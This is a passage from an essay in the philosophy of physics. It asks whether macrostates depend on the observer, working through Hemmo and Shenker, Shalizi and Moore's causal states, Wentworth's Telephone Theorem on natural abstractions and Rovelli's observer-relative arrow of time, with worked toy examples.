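The rule also needs probabilities, which a list of accessible pairs does not supply. Hemmo and Shenker could not easily supply them in advance, since they hold that physicists should choose a probability measure to fit the observed frequencies of macrostates, which requires having the macrostates first. A reviewer of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that such frequencies barely constrain the measure. If a gas that starts in one macrostate ends up in each of two others half the time, a measure that puts all its weight on just two microstates fits the data as well as one spread smoothly over many. The reviewer favours plausibility arguments for smooth measures, partly because calculations that use them succeed so often. That is reasonable, but macrostates defined with such a measure depend on an assumption about probability as well as on the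 interaction.

### Whether a measuring device selects a quantity

Hemmo and Shenker themselves later raised a related difficulty in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (2022), which discusses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about which computation a physical system performs. Suppose a system passes through eight states. If we label them alternately 1 and 0, the process produces the string 10101010. If we label the first four 1 and the last four 0, the same process produces 11110000. Hemmo and Shenker point out that choosing the labels amounts to choosing a partition, and ask whether the system's interaction with a measuring device could settle that choice.

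They conclude that a device "does not select a preferred macrovariable" of the system, where a macrovariable is a quantity whose values sort the microstates into macrostates. They reason that the device has many macrovariables of its own. An electromagnetic interaction may correlate one feature of the device with one feature of the system, while gravity correlates a different pair of features at the same time. Nothing in either object makes one pair preferred. A second device could read the first, but it would also have several macrovariables, and so would a third.

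Hemmo and Shenker stop this regress by identifying the mind with the brain. On their view, a macrovariable of an observer's brain is the observer's experience, and this is why the observer sees the world in terms of whichever outside quantities are correlated with that macrovariable. They argue that physics cannot single out a partition in any other way. Accepting this would be a serious problem for a defender of natural abstractions, because the hypothesis is supposed to cover a wide variety of cognitive systems. Before asking which concepts an AI system would form, researchers would have to find out whether it had experiences and which of its physical states those experiences were.

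The defender can avoid part of this problem by returning to the accessible region. If the electromagnetic and gravitational pairs of features both match in the strict sense within the same A, then each partition of the system merges cells of the one finest partition that A determines. The regress does not affect that partition, so it does not affect S either. It does affect the next step, in which an observer keeps some of the distinctions in S and ignores others. Experience could settle this step, but so might a small memory or a definite goal, if physics fixes those.

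### Distinguishable and lawful partitions

A clean partition with a clear physical origin may still not help predict anything. Hemmo and Shenker distinguish two features of the familiar macrostates: people can tell them apart, and they obey regularities, such as the law that for a fixed quantity of ideal gas, the pressure times the volume, divided by the temperature, stays constant. These regularities do not depend on observers. Temperature, pressure and volume each partition the microstates of a gas, and the law relates the three partitions whether or not anybody measures them.

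Gömöri and colleagues agree with Hemmo and Shenker that the match between what thermometers can distinguish and what appears in the gas law is contingent. The first depends on how a thermometer interacts with the gas, and the second on how the gas molecules interact with one another. They imagine a world in which gases obey the same law but nothing expands when heated, no heat flows from one body to another, and none of the other processes our thermometers rely on occurs. Temperature would still appear in the law, but it would not be a macrostate relative to any observer.

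Whether a person can read the temperature of a gas from a thermometer also depends on whether two partitions of the thermometer's microstates coincide. One partition matches the temperature of the gas, and the other consists of the mercury levels that a human eye can distinguish. The two coincide in an ordinary thermometer, but a thermometer filled with a perfectly invisible liquid would track the temperature just as well, and nobody could read it.

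The match is contingent in the sense that the definitions do not guarantee it, but it need not be a coincidence in our world. A thermometer warms up when gas molecules collide with the molecules of its glass and pass energy to them, and energy spreads through the gas in the same way. A pressure gauge responds to the force of molecules striking a surface, which is the pressure in the gas law. Instruments are made of the same kinds of matter as the things they measure, so we would expect their responses to match at least some regularities. This helps the defenders, but it depends on particular facts about matter and does not follow from observers being physical.

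Hemmo and Shenker suggest that natural selection might explain why human perception fits the thermodynamic regularities. Animals that could detect heat would have had an advantage over animals that responded to patterns with no predictive use. This could explain why we perceive temperature, but it would not show that temperature is the only kind of variable a creature could use to survive. Like Soto, Hemmo and Shenker allow that other sets of microstates may also behave regularly. They add that we have no theories about such sets because we cannot perceive them.

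One response is to define macrostates through observations and dynamics together, as Shalizi and Moore do in *What Is a Macrostate?* (2024). James Clerk Maxwell and the physicist E. T. Jaynes both suggested that thermodynamics reflects a human point of view. In *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (2023), Robertson and Prunkl question whether human observers have any special place in the theory. They argue that thermodynamics is relative to the resources available to an agent, and that it is objective even though it isn't fundamental. This makes human perception less important, but the description still varies with the agent, because agents can have different resources.

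### What the construction takes as given

The definitions require two inputs, and the first is a division of the world into observer and system. In the case of different partitions above, the first observer alone distinguishes {z₁, z₂} from {z₃}, and the second alone distinguishes {z₁} from {z₂, z₃}. If we treat the two as a single observer with joint states (x₁, y₁), (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₂), that observer distinguishes all three microstates, although only the dividing line has changed and the physical situation is the same. Much the same happens when we count a chemist's thermometer as part of the chemist. Gömöri and colleagues use one symbol for a person and for an instrument, which causes no mathematical problem. But the formalism gives no reason to draw the line in one place rather than another, and picking out an observer may itself require a coarse-graining.

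The other input is A. Gömöri and colleagues say that A's shape depends on the interaction and the surrounding physical conditions, but they do not derive it from any particular force or instrument. Their definitions also don't restrict A. For any partition of the toy gas's sixteen microstates, including one of Soto's shuffled partitions, we can imagine a gauge with one state for each class and let A contain exactly the pairs in which the gauge shows the gas's class. The shuffled classes are then macrostates relative to this gauge, by the same definition that makes the left-count a macrostate relative to an ordinary gauge.

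For a real gas, such a gauge would have to respond identically to microstates with no evident mechanical similarity, and differently to microstates that differ only in the position of one molecule. Whether it could work depends on the forces between the gauge and the gas, and on how much noise the gauge could tolerate.

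## What dynamics and local noise rule out

If a gauge were built to sort a real gas into shuffled classes, knowing the class might not help anyone predict what the gas does next, and noise might erase the differences between classes before they reached the gauge. These obstacles are the strongest part of the defenders' reply because they don't depend on what the observer wants.

### Refining a partition until it predicts itself

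Shalizi and Moore begin *What Is a Macrostate?* with an old puzzle about entropy. If entropy merely measured somebody's ignorance, an ice cube would melt when that person became ignorant enough of it. A purely physical account also has a problem, because if physics alone determined the macrostates, only one level of description should be right. Yet physicists describe a fluid by its overall totals, by densities that vary from place to place, or by the number of molecules in each small range of position and velocity, and several of these levels have well-tested theories.

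Their solution starts from the partition given by whatever the observer can measure. Shalizi and Moore then check whether the current reading predicts later readings as well as the whole record of past readings does. When it does, the sequence of readings satisfies the Markov condition:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, sₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₂, …) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ).

For a particle moving at an unknown constant velocity, position and velocity together pass this test, but position alone fails because it isn't enough to predict where the particle will be next.

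A partition that fails the test needs more detail. For example, a ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields previously applied to it, but this dependence disappears once the observer also measures the current magnetisation. The dynamics do not always determine which extra quantity to measure. For an ideal gas with known pressure and volume, adding the temperature yields the same macrostates as adding the number of molecules.

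Other partitions contain too much detail. In a nematic liquid crystal, the molecules are rods that look the same when turned end over end. An instrument that reported their average direction as an arrow would choose between two opposite arrows at random, so the observer loses nothing by merging them. How much detail is useful also depends on the interval between measurements. If an observer records the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, while the gas stays at a fixed temperature, each reading is useless for predicting the next, so all the macrostates merge into one. Energy helps predict the distant future only if no energy enters or leaves the gas.

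### Causal states

To find the right amount of detail, Shalizi and Moore group histories of readings into causal states. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′).

The causal state predicts future readings as well as the complete history does, so I(causal state; future) = I(history; future). No other grouping of histories that predicts equally well has lower entropy. Such a grouping cannot mix histories that give different probabilities for future readings, since that would lose information. Apart from histories with zero probability, each of its groups therefore lies inside a single causal state, so it can only add distinctions that don't improve prediction. The sequence of causal states also satisfies the Markov condition, even when the original readings do not.

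Once the readings are given, the dynamics determine which distinctions to add or drop. This narrows the choice a good deal, but the readings are an input. Shalizi and Moore trace them to what the observer can measure and chooses to predict, and conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions." They explain why several levels of description coexist in the same way. An observer needs local densities to predict local densities, but can ignore them when interested only in the totals.

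They admit that they can't explain why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, and they know of nobody who can. The direction of the rods, by contrast, is useful only in liquid crystals. A defender of natural abstractions would want to know why temperature applies so widely, because a variable that works everywhere is the best candidate for one that every observer would adopt.

Shalizi and Moore offer a way to compare partitions that does not depend on what anyone wants to know. The predictive efficiency of a description is the information its present state gives about the future, divided by the entropy of the present state. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 give information about the future when the time step is a millisecond, so the efficiency is 0.87. Specifying the full microstate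 takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them give information about the future even when the time step is a nanosecond, so the efficiency is about 0.5. The gap would be wider with equal time steps. This favours the coarse description of argon over the complete one, but it does not rule out another coarse description that would do as well.

### Two noisy bits

A system of two bits, a and b, shows how much the dynamics determine. Both bits start out random, and at every step each flips independently with probability 0.1. Their parity is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. The system has four microstates (00, 01, 10 and 11), which can be partitioned in fifteen ways.

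A partition is closed if all the microstates in a class have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other classes. The current class then predicts the next class as well as the microstate does. Exactly three of the seven partitions into two classes are closed: those by the value of a, the value of b and the parity. The parity changes when exactly one bit flips, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 whatever the bits are.

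The other four partitions into two classes separate one microstate from the remaining three. One of them records only whether both bits are 1. The system moves to 11 with probability 0.09 from 01 but only 0.01 from 00, so knowing only that the bits are not both 1 isn't enough to determine the probability of moving to 11.

An observer who could see only this answer would find that earlier answers help predict the next one. Suppose the current answer is "no". The chance of a "yes" at the next step is about 0.086 if the previous answer was "yes", and 0.079 if the last "yes" came one step earlier. As the run of "no" answers grows, the chance falls towards 0.058. For this observer, the causal state is the number of steps since the last "yes". Shalizi and Moore identify causal states with sets of microstates, which works when the underlying motion is deterministic. With random flips, a history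 gives only probabilities for the microstates.

An observer who could improve the instrument would do better to separate 00 from 01 and 10. This gives the number of 1s, which is closed, and no coarser closed partition still shows whether both bits are 1. An observer who starts from a or from the parity has no reason to refine it. So different starting observables lead to different closed partitions.

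Seven of the fifteen partitions are closed altogether, counting the trivial one and the complete description. Predictive efficiency gives some ranking among them.

| Description | Entropy (bits) | Information about the next step (bits) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| b | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Parity | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number of 1s | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

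The parity comes last, but a and b tie with each other and with the complete description.

The dynamics also undercut part of Soto's argument, which assumed that every shuffle of the microstates is equally good. Four microstates can be shuffled in 24 ways, and only eight of these leave all the transition probabilities unchanged. Those eight are the shuffle that leaves everything in place, swapping the two bits, swapping 0 and 1 within a bit, and combinations of these swaps. None of them turns *a* into the parity. The symmetry Soto relied on between ordinary and shuffled variables therefore mostly disappears once the description includes the dynamics.

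An observer's channel further limits what the observer can learn. If the channel touches only a, the observer can distinguish a = 0 from a = 1 but learns nothing about the parity, because b is as likely to match a as not. The same is true of a channel that touches only b. Requiring each channel to touch only one bit therefore excludes the parity, but doesn't determine which bit an observer will track. Since a and b are independent, an observer of a and an observer of b would share no information, even though both satisfy the requirement.

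### Distance as a number of noisy steps

Wentworth's version of the argument concerns what happens between a thing and its observer. In his Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, each variable has a set of "nearby" variables. He measures distance in noisy interactions, so a metre of vacuum can be shorter than a millimetre of air.

*The Telephone Theorem* gives the example of measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Heat reaches that air through successive layers of air in between. The distant air is cooler than the toaster, but the observer can correct for this if the cooling is predictable. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small air currents, destroy information.

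The data-processing inequality makes this exact. If X influences Z only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof splits the information that Y and Z jointly give about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The term I(X; Z | Y) is zero because Z contains no information about X beyond what is in Y. The term I(X; Y | Z) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. No lens, amplifier or calculation applied after Y can recover information about X that is missing from Y.

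Wentworth's theorem applies this inequality to a long chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which M₀ is the source and each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. That is why the information about the source levels off, provided that it is finite to begin with. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* works out, for variables with finitely many values, what it takes for a step to lose nothing. The layers Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain equal information about M₀ exactly when there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that

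fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

and each function keeps everything its layer reveals about M₀. In the sealed box of gas, the total energy can play the part of both functions.

The chain condition requires every route from the source to pass through every layer. A shell of air around the toaster does not meet this condition if the observer can also see the heating elements glow. The layer would have to include the light passing through the shell as well as the air.

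### What the theorem leaves open

*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the review by Erik and colleagues, examines the functions fₙ. The natural choice for fₙ(m) is the conditional distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ = m), the best estimate of the source anyone could make from layer n. With this choice, the theorem shows only that the estimate stops changing as the layers get farther away, not that it is simple or resembles a temperature.

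The theorem also holds for a perfectly isolated classical gas, where no detail is lost because the exact microstate at any moment determines the microstate at every other moment, so noise has to be assumed separately.

Wentworth's slides give some evidence, beyond what the theorem provides, that real summaries are small, though it comes from one example. The example lists the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how strongly quantities vary together along each independent direction. The largest is nearly 5,000 times the second, so almost all of the covariance lies along a single direction.

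The constraints also don't have to hold exactly at any stage. *The Telephone Theorem* describes a loophole that starts with a piece of string. Somebody cuts two new strings to match its length, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, and throws the original away. They then do the same with each new string, and so on. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and their average estimates the original length with an error of σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. With one copy per round, the error would grow as σ√n, without limit. The two-copy scheme therefore keeps the original length partly recoverable after any number of rounds, even though the average almost never stays exactly the same from one round to the next.

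Whether information about a thing reaches an observer therefore depends on the number of parallel routes between them as well as the number of noisy steps. A fact that leaves many separate traces can travel much farther than a fact that leaves one.

A reader of Wentworth's post made a different objection, that the function fₙ summarises a distant layer to estimate one fixed source, whereas an abstraction of a toaster should summarise the toaster to predict all sorts of distant things. Those things might depend on different details of the toaster, and the theorem doesn't show that any detail is irrelevant to all of them.

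Wentworth has since described to Erik and colleagues a version that needs no chain of layers. It starts with n variables and a target Y, and removes the variables one at a time, each time taking the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed H(Y), so at least one removal must lose no more than H(Y)/n. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, that is 0.01 bits. At that point, removing any one of the remaining variables would lose almost nothing, so the information they still carry about Y must be redundant. The hope is that interesting abstractions appear at such plateaus. This version still requires someone to choose Y and the list of variables.

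### Parity and majority

Local noise can exclude a variable much more thoroughly than it does in the two-bit system. For example, an observer might receive 101 random bits, each of which flips independently with probability 0.1 on the way. The majority of the original bits is whether more of them are 1 than 0, and their parity is whether the number of 1s is odd.

To compare them, write the two values of each variable as +1 and −1, and define the correlation between source and reading as the average of their product. For a single bit this is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The parity is the product of all the bits, so its correlation is

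0.8¹⁰¹ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

For the majority, when there are many bits, the correlation is close to

(2/π) arcsin 0.8 ≈ 0.59.

An observer who guesses the original majority from the majority of the readings is right about 80 per cent of the time, but one who guesses the original parity from the parity of the readings is right only 50.000000008 per cent of the time. No other method does better on parity, because the parity of the readings contains all the information they carry about the original parity.

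The gap arises because every flip reverses the parity, but flips change the majority only if the counts of ones and zeros are close enough for a few bits to decide it. About ten bits flip on average, and the parity stays the same only if the number of flips is even.

The same calculation covers parities of smaller groups. A parity of k bits keeps a correlation of 0.8ᵏ, which is below 0.1 for any group of more than ten bits. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ groups, and fewer than one in 10¹⁷ of them has ten or fewer bits. So noise makes nearly all of these parities useless to every observer who sees the bits only through the noise.

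But the majority is not uniquely robust to noise. Each bit keeps a correlation of 0.8, which is higher than the majority's 0.59, and the majority of the first 51 bits keeps about the same correlation as the majority of all 101. An observer with a small memory might have reason to prefer one overall count to a list of bits, but this depends on its memory and on what it wants to predict.

The result also holds only for a single pass. If the observer receives eleven copies of the bits, each with independent noise, it can estimate each bit by majority vote. Each vote is wrong about three times in ten thousand, and the parity computed from the votes has a correlation of 0.94 with the original, so the observer gets the parity right about 97 per cent of the time. This is the string loophole again, and it closes if the noise affects the source before anyone observes it, because all the copies then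 contain the same errors.

More layers of noise eventually destroy the majority too. Its correlation is about 0.07 after ten steps and zero in the limit, so the Telephone Theorem's infinite-distance summary of these bits is empty. The majority is a useful summary only over a limited range of distances. Erik and colleagues think the theory should address such cases but doesn't.

Larger systems extend that range, though slowly. If 60 per cent of the source's N bits are 1s, the expected excess over one half after n steps is 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ, while random variation in the proportion is about 0.5/√N. The variation becomes larger than the excess after about three steps for 101 bits, and after about 111 steps for 10²³ bits, roughly the number of molecules in a few litres of air. This fits Shalizi and Moore's suggestion that so many good macroscopic variables are totals over a system's parts because, when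 the parts are nearly independent, their total behaves more regularly as the system grows.

### Noise that acts on one bit at a time

The case against parity depends on noise that acts separately on each bit. Suppose the noise instead swaps bits without flipping them, so that after enough steps any bit could be anywhere. The number of 1s never changes, so the majority survives, and so does the parity, which is just whether that number is odd. The noise erases the positions of individual bits. An observer could still get the parity wrong by miscounting the 1s by one, but that error would come from the instrument's limited precision.

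The dependence shows up when the two-bit system is described by a and the parity, which together determine both bits. Here a flips with probability 0.1 and the parity with probability 0.18. They flip together with probability 0.09, rather than the 0.018 expected if the flips were independent, because the parity changes whenever a flips alone. The flips of b and the parity are correlated in the same way. Of the three ways to describe this system with two yes-or-no variables, only the original bits have independent noise. A theorist could therefore identify a and b as a special pair from the transition probabilities, without mentioning an observer.

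Under a different noise model, at each step a flips alone with probability 0.1, b flips alone with probability 0.1, and both flip together with probability 0.1. Each of a, b and the parity then changes with probability 0.2, and any two of them change together with probability 0.1, so the noise looks the same in all three codings. All fifteen partitions are closed, and all 24 shuffles leave the transition probabilities unchanged, so the dynamics exclude nothing and Soto's argument applies in full. An observer might still have a channel that touched only a, but then a would be special only because of how the observer was built.

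The kind of noise in a world is a fact about that world, and ours seems to resemble the favourable kind. The disturbances to gas molecules are not strictly independent, because a collision changes the momenta of two molecules by equal and opposite amounts, leaving their total momentum unchanged. But each collision involves only a couple of molecules that are close together. A defender of natural abstractions can argue that the right variables are those in which disturbances stay confined to a few neighbours, and that a coding that mixed distant patches of matter would turn every small local event into a coordinated change across many variables. How one describes the inside of a single patch would matter much less.

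This is a good argument against most of the shuffled variables, but it does not always decide between the descriptions that physicists use. In the example of two particles on a line, the two positions share one bit of information, while the centre of mass and the separation share none. Suppose each particle also receives small random kicks, independent of each other and normally distributed with the same spread. The sum and difference of two such kicks are also independent, so the kicks to the centre of mass are independent of the kicks to the separation. The test that picked out a and b therefore cannot distinguish between these two descriptions.

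Kicks with any other distribution would break the tie, but thermal kicks are the sum of many small collisions, so their distribution is very close to normal. The defender has to appeal to something besides the statistics of the noise, such as the fact that each collision happens at one particle's location and none happens at the centre of mass. The argument then assumes that the world is divided into places, and it needs observers whose channels match that division.

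## Rovelli's model, in which every coarse-graining has its observer

If there is no limit on how a physical system can couple to its surroundings, observers' channels need not match the division of the world into places. Carlo Rovelli, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, has described a model world that allows a huge range of couplings. Like the defenders, he starts from the premise that interactions determine which variables an observer uses, but he concludes that even the difference between past and future may depend on the observer.

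The laws of mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards, yet eggs break and never reassemble. Physicists usually trace this to the early universe, which had very low entropy, so entropy has been able to rise ever since. Low-entropy microstates are a tiny minority, so it is puzzling that the universe began in one. *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (Rovelli, 2014) proposes that the early universe may have been in an ordinary microstate, and that its entropy was low only relative to the variables through which we interact with it. *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (Rovelli, 2015) develops the idea and compares it to the daily rotation of the sky, a real phenomenon that results from the Earth's motion.

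### Entropy relative to a coupling

In these papers a family of macroscopic observables A₁, A₂, …, which are functions of the microstate, partitions the microstates by its values. The entropy of a microstate s is the logarithm of the size of its class:

S_A(s) = log ∫ ds′ ∏ₙ δ(Aₙ(s′) − Aₙ(s)).

The delta functions restrict the integral to the class of microstates s′ for which every observable has the same value as it has for s, and the integral gives the size of that class. With finitely many microstates, the entropy is the logarithm of the number in the class. The same microstate can therefore have different entropies for different families of observables.

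Rovelli argues that this does not make thermodynamics subjective, because the macroscopic observables of a system are the ones that couple to something outside it. If the air in a box interacts with the outside through one ordinary piston, for example, the relevant variable is its total volume. If it interacts through two pistons, one permeable to oxygen and the other to nitrogen, each piston pushes on only one of the gases, and the volumes of the two gases become separate variables.

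The difference shows up when the gases mix. Suppose oxygen and nitrogen are on opposite sides of a wall, in the proportions of air and at equal temperature and pressure, and the wall is then removed. The total volume stays the same, so the entropy for the single piston does not change, but for the selective pistons it rises by about 0.74 bits per molecule. Both figures are correct. An engineer could have extracted work from the mixing with the selective pistons but not with one ordinary piston. Rovelli (2018), in *Where was past low-entropy?*, calls an entropy of this kind "objective but relative to O", where O is the second system. Soto's restatement gave natural abstractions the same status.

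### Twenty balls in a box

Rovelli then imagines N distinguishable large balls bouncing in a box. For every subset, he adds one small ball of negligible mass. The large balls in the subset attract this small ball towards their centre of mass, and nothing else affects it. A small ball may therefore interact with many large ones, but only through one variable, their average position. That variable defines a coarse-graining of the large balls, and so an entropy.

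With N = 20 there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 small balls. Suppose ten large balls start on the right. The counting is simpler if we replace the average position of a subset with the number of its members on the right, and leave out the balls outside the subset, which only add a constant to the entropy.

For the small ball that couples to exactly those ten, the entropy starts at log₂ 1 = 0, because all ten are on the right and that can happen in only one way. Once the balls have mixed, about five of the ten will be on the right. There are 252 ways to choose which five, so the entropy is log₂ 252, or about 8 bits. With so few balls, the entropy keeps fluctuating, averaging about 7.3 bits and returning to zero about once in every 512 random arrangements. Rovelli claims a steady increase only for large N.

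If ten balls are on the left at the end of the same motion, about five of those ten were on the left at the start. Relative to the small ball that couples to this group, entropy therefore falls from about 8 bits to zero. Relative to a small ball that couples to all twenty, entropy starts at its maximum of 17.5 bits, because ten of the twenty are on the right at the start, which can happen in 184,756 ways, more than for any other split. From there it can only fall slightly.

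Most couplings give no strong arrow of time. Of the small balls, 184,756 couple to exactly ten large ones, and they divide as follows.

| Members of the subset on the right at the start | Arrangements | Starting entropy (bits) | Number of small balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 or 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 200 |
| 8 or 2 | 45 | 5.5 | 4,050 |
| 7 or 3 | 120 | 6.9 | 28,800 |
| 6 or 4 | 210 | 7.7 | 88,200 |
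| 5 | 252 | 8.0 | 63,504 |

### The conjecture and its cost to the reply

Rovelli generalises from this model to the conjecture that in any sufficiently complex system, some subsystem interacts with the rest in a way that defines a coarse-graining under which the second law of thermodynamics holds, in one direction of time or the other. In 2014 he conjectured only that suitable observables exist. In 2015 he added that a corresponding physical subsystem exists, which is a much stronger claim. The stronger claim is true by construction in the model, because there is a small ball for every subset.

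The force law fixes each small ball's variable, so the variable isn't chosen, but together the small balls use every subset. If physics allows couplings this freely, then coupling does fix an observer's variables, but that doesn't rule out any variables. The model covers only the average positions of subsets, not every possible partition. But a force that depended on some other function of the positions, however contrived, would supply an observer for that function too, so each of Soto's shuffled partitions could have an observer.

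The quantum version of the conjecture goes further, and Rovelli gives a short argument for it. When two quantum systems are entangled, neither has a definite state of its own, and the resulting uncertainty about one of them is its entanglement entropy. This entropy depends on how one divides the whole into two parts. For any initial state, one can choose a mathematical division that makes the state a product of a state of one part and a state of the other, with zero entanglement entropy. The entropy then generally grows as the whole system evolves. The argument works because it allows any division, including those in which physicists would recognise neither part as an object.

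### How many observers the conjecture needs

It is easy to overlook how many small balls the ball model needs. A left–right microstate of twenty balls is a list of the balls on the right, so there are exactly as many small balls as microstates, one tailored to each. A model with 266 large balls would need about 10⁸⁰ small ones, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

With fewer observers, the effect nearly disappears. Suppose there are M observers, each with a coarse-graining into at most K macrostates. A macrostate whose entropy is at least D bits below the logarithm of the total number of microstates contains at most a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of them. So for one observer, at most a fraction K × 2⁻ᴰ of all microstates lie in such macrostates, and the fraction of microstates that look this special to any of the observers is at most

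M × K × 2⁻ᴰ.

For a mole of gas, take M = 10⁸⁰ and K = 6 × 10²³, which is enough macrostates for a count of molecules. The chance that a random microstate looks at least 400 bits below the maximum to any observer is then less than 10⁻¹⁶. A mole of gas that starts in one half of its box is about 6 × 10²³ bits below the maximum. No realistic number of observers with couplings set in advance would make an ordinary microstate look that far below the maximum.

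*Anthropic Selection for a Low-Entropy Past* (2024) argues that a similar limit applies to whole universes. If all world states are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a non-equilibrium past, given what we observe locally, shrinks to zero as the world grows. This holds for every observer unless the information needed to encode the observer's coarse-graining grows in proportion to the size of the world. The small balls are such an exception, because specifying which of N balls belong to a subset takes N bits.

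Limiting the observer's complexity helps the defenders of natural abstractions. Descriptions of b bits can specify at most 2ᵇ animals or computers, and so at most 2ᵇ coarse-grainings, which means that nearly all the shuffled partitions of a large system have no observer of modest complexity. But a great many coarse-grainings remain, and the lengths of their descriptions depend on the language used. Changing the language changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits. That is too few to give an arbitrary subset of a mole of molecules a short description, but it can easily change which of the short descriptions is shortest.

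### Objections from Albert, Hartle and Wald

In the 2015 paper, Rovelli answers objections that other physicists and philosophers had raised to the idea. One is that the idea merely shifts the problem from why the universe was in a strange state to why we belong to a strange subsystem. Rovelli accepts this, but argues that the shift helps, just as it is easier to explain why the Earth rotates than why the whole cosmos does. The comparison makes his proposal look somewhat stronger than it is. Astronomers can see other rotating planets and know how planets come to rotate, whereas nobody has found a subsystem with a reversed arrow of time or knows how one would form.

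A participant in *The 'time oriented coarse graining' hypothesis*, an online discussion of the 2014 paper, made a charge much like Soto's. The participant objected that the argument is circular, since entropy increases because our brains pick out certain variables, and our brains work as they do because they obey the second law. Later in the thread, the participant accepted that the reply about the Earth answers this in a sense, because a peculiar state is easier to explain in a small system than in a large one.

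The philosopher of physics David Albert objected that the real universe has only a few fundamental interactions, so couplings can't be as arbitrary as in the model. Rovelli answers that these few interactions allow innumerable channels. Light can have any of infinitely many waveforms, and human eyes extract three numbers from it. A radio picks out one narrow band of the electromagnetic spectrum.

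These examples show that there are many channels, but not as many as he needs. An eye or a radio selects light by its frequency, and responds the same way to any two photons with the same frequency, direction and polarisation. The small balls require a force that acts on one large ball but not on another exactly like it. Quantum theory doesn't allow such a force for molecules of the same kind, because no physical quantity depends on which of two identical molecules is which. The selective pistons work because oxygen and nitrogen differ. For every subset of a mole of gas to have its own coupling, each of the 6 × 10²³ molecules would have to be of a different kind. So Albert's objection succeeds against the model as a picture of ordinary gases, though it leaves open how many other unfamiliar variables a few forces could couple to.

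James Hartle, who worked with Murray Gell-Mann on how observers arise in a quantum universe, asked whether the variables we actually use are diverse enough for the mechanism to work. These variables are averages of conserved quantities, such as energy, over regions of space and time. Rovelli says the averages are diverse enough because they carry a very large amount of information, as our eyesight shows. He adds that in quantum gravity the regions themselves are not fundamental and may emerge in the same observer-dependent way.

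The first part of the answer misses the point, because the amount of information isn't the issue. In a gas at equilibrium, every sizeable region holds close to its share of the molecules and the energy, both at the beginning and at the end of the motion. An observer restricted to regional averages can choose which regions to average over but not which molecules, and will find high entropy throughout. The second part is a serious possibility. If spatial regions also depend on the observer's coupling, the defenders lose the division into places that their case against shuffled variables relies on. But no established theory implies that regions depend on the coupling.

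Rovelli also considers the objection that our variables are simply the natural ones. He answers that "natural" too often means what we are used to, as when some people find it natural to write from left to right and others from right to left. The warning is fair, but the comparison is weak, because people can learn to write in either direction, whereas no amount of practice would let anyone push on half of the oxygen molecules in a room.

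In the last of these objections, Robert Wald asked whether entropy defined by a special coupling would not rise to its maximum as fast as molecules collide and then only fluctuate. Rovelli replies that reaching equilibrium can take far longer than a collision. This is true even in an ordinary gas. If the molecules on one side of a one-metre box of still air could be marked, the marked molecules would take more than an hour to spread evenly by diffusion.

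### Why we would be a special subsystem

If few subsystems have a coupling that yields a strong arrow of time, we need to explain why we belong to one. The 2014 paper gives an anthropic answer, one that appeals to the conditions for our own existence. Evolution, memory and learning all need rising entropy, so creatures that think about time can arise only where entropy rises. Rovelli compares the question to asking why we live in an unusual part of the universe that has liquid water, when we are the kind of thing that develops where there is liquid water.

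This is reasonable, but we know that the universe contains places with liquid water and places without, whereas the special subsystems are only conjectured to exist. The answer also explains too little. In the table, couplings with a slight entropy gradient vastly outnumber those with a steep one, and the imbalance is far greater for large systems. If we were a random one of the subsystems with enough of a gradient for life, we should expect our gradient to be barely enough. But stars burn their fuel in the same direction of time in every galaxy we can see, including galaxies that make no difference to life on Earth.

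In Rovelli's concrete example, the Earth radiates away as much energy as it receives from the Sun, but at lower frequencies. Energy E contains E/hν photons, where ν is the frequency and h is Planck's constant, so the Earth emits roughly twenty photons for each one it receives. Entropy roughly follows the number of photons, and life depends on the difference between what arrives and what leaves. Living things can use this difference because they respond to energy and frequency and ignore most details of the electromagnetic field. This coupling is not exotic. Energy and frequency over small regions are just the kind of variable Hartle had in mind.

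Three years later Rovelli and Vidotto (2018), in *Pre-big-bang black-hole remnants and past low entropy*, conceded that the earlier paper had not made clear how our subsystem is special. They suggested that dark matter might consist of remnants of black holes that formed before the big bang, when the universe was contracting towards a bounce. On their estimate, the insides of these remnants made up all but one part in 10⁵² of the volume of space at the bounce. In this scenario we come from the tiny part outside, which makes our position highly unusual. They called the scenario incomplete because they had not worked out how being outside the remnants determines a coarse-graining, or why that coarse-graining gives a low past entropy. If being outside does determine a coarse-graining, everyone outside might well share it, so the scenario would offer little reason to expect observers on different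 planets to coarse-grain the world differently.

### Later assessments

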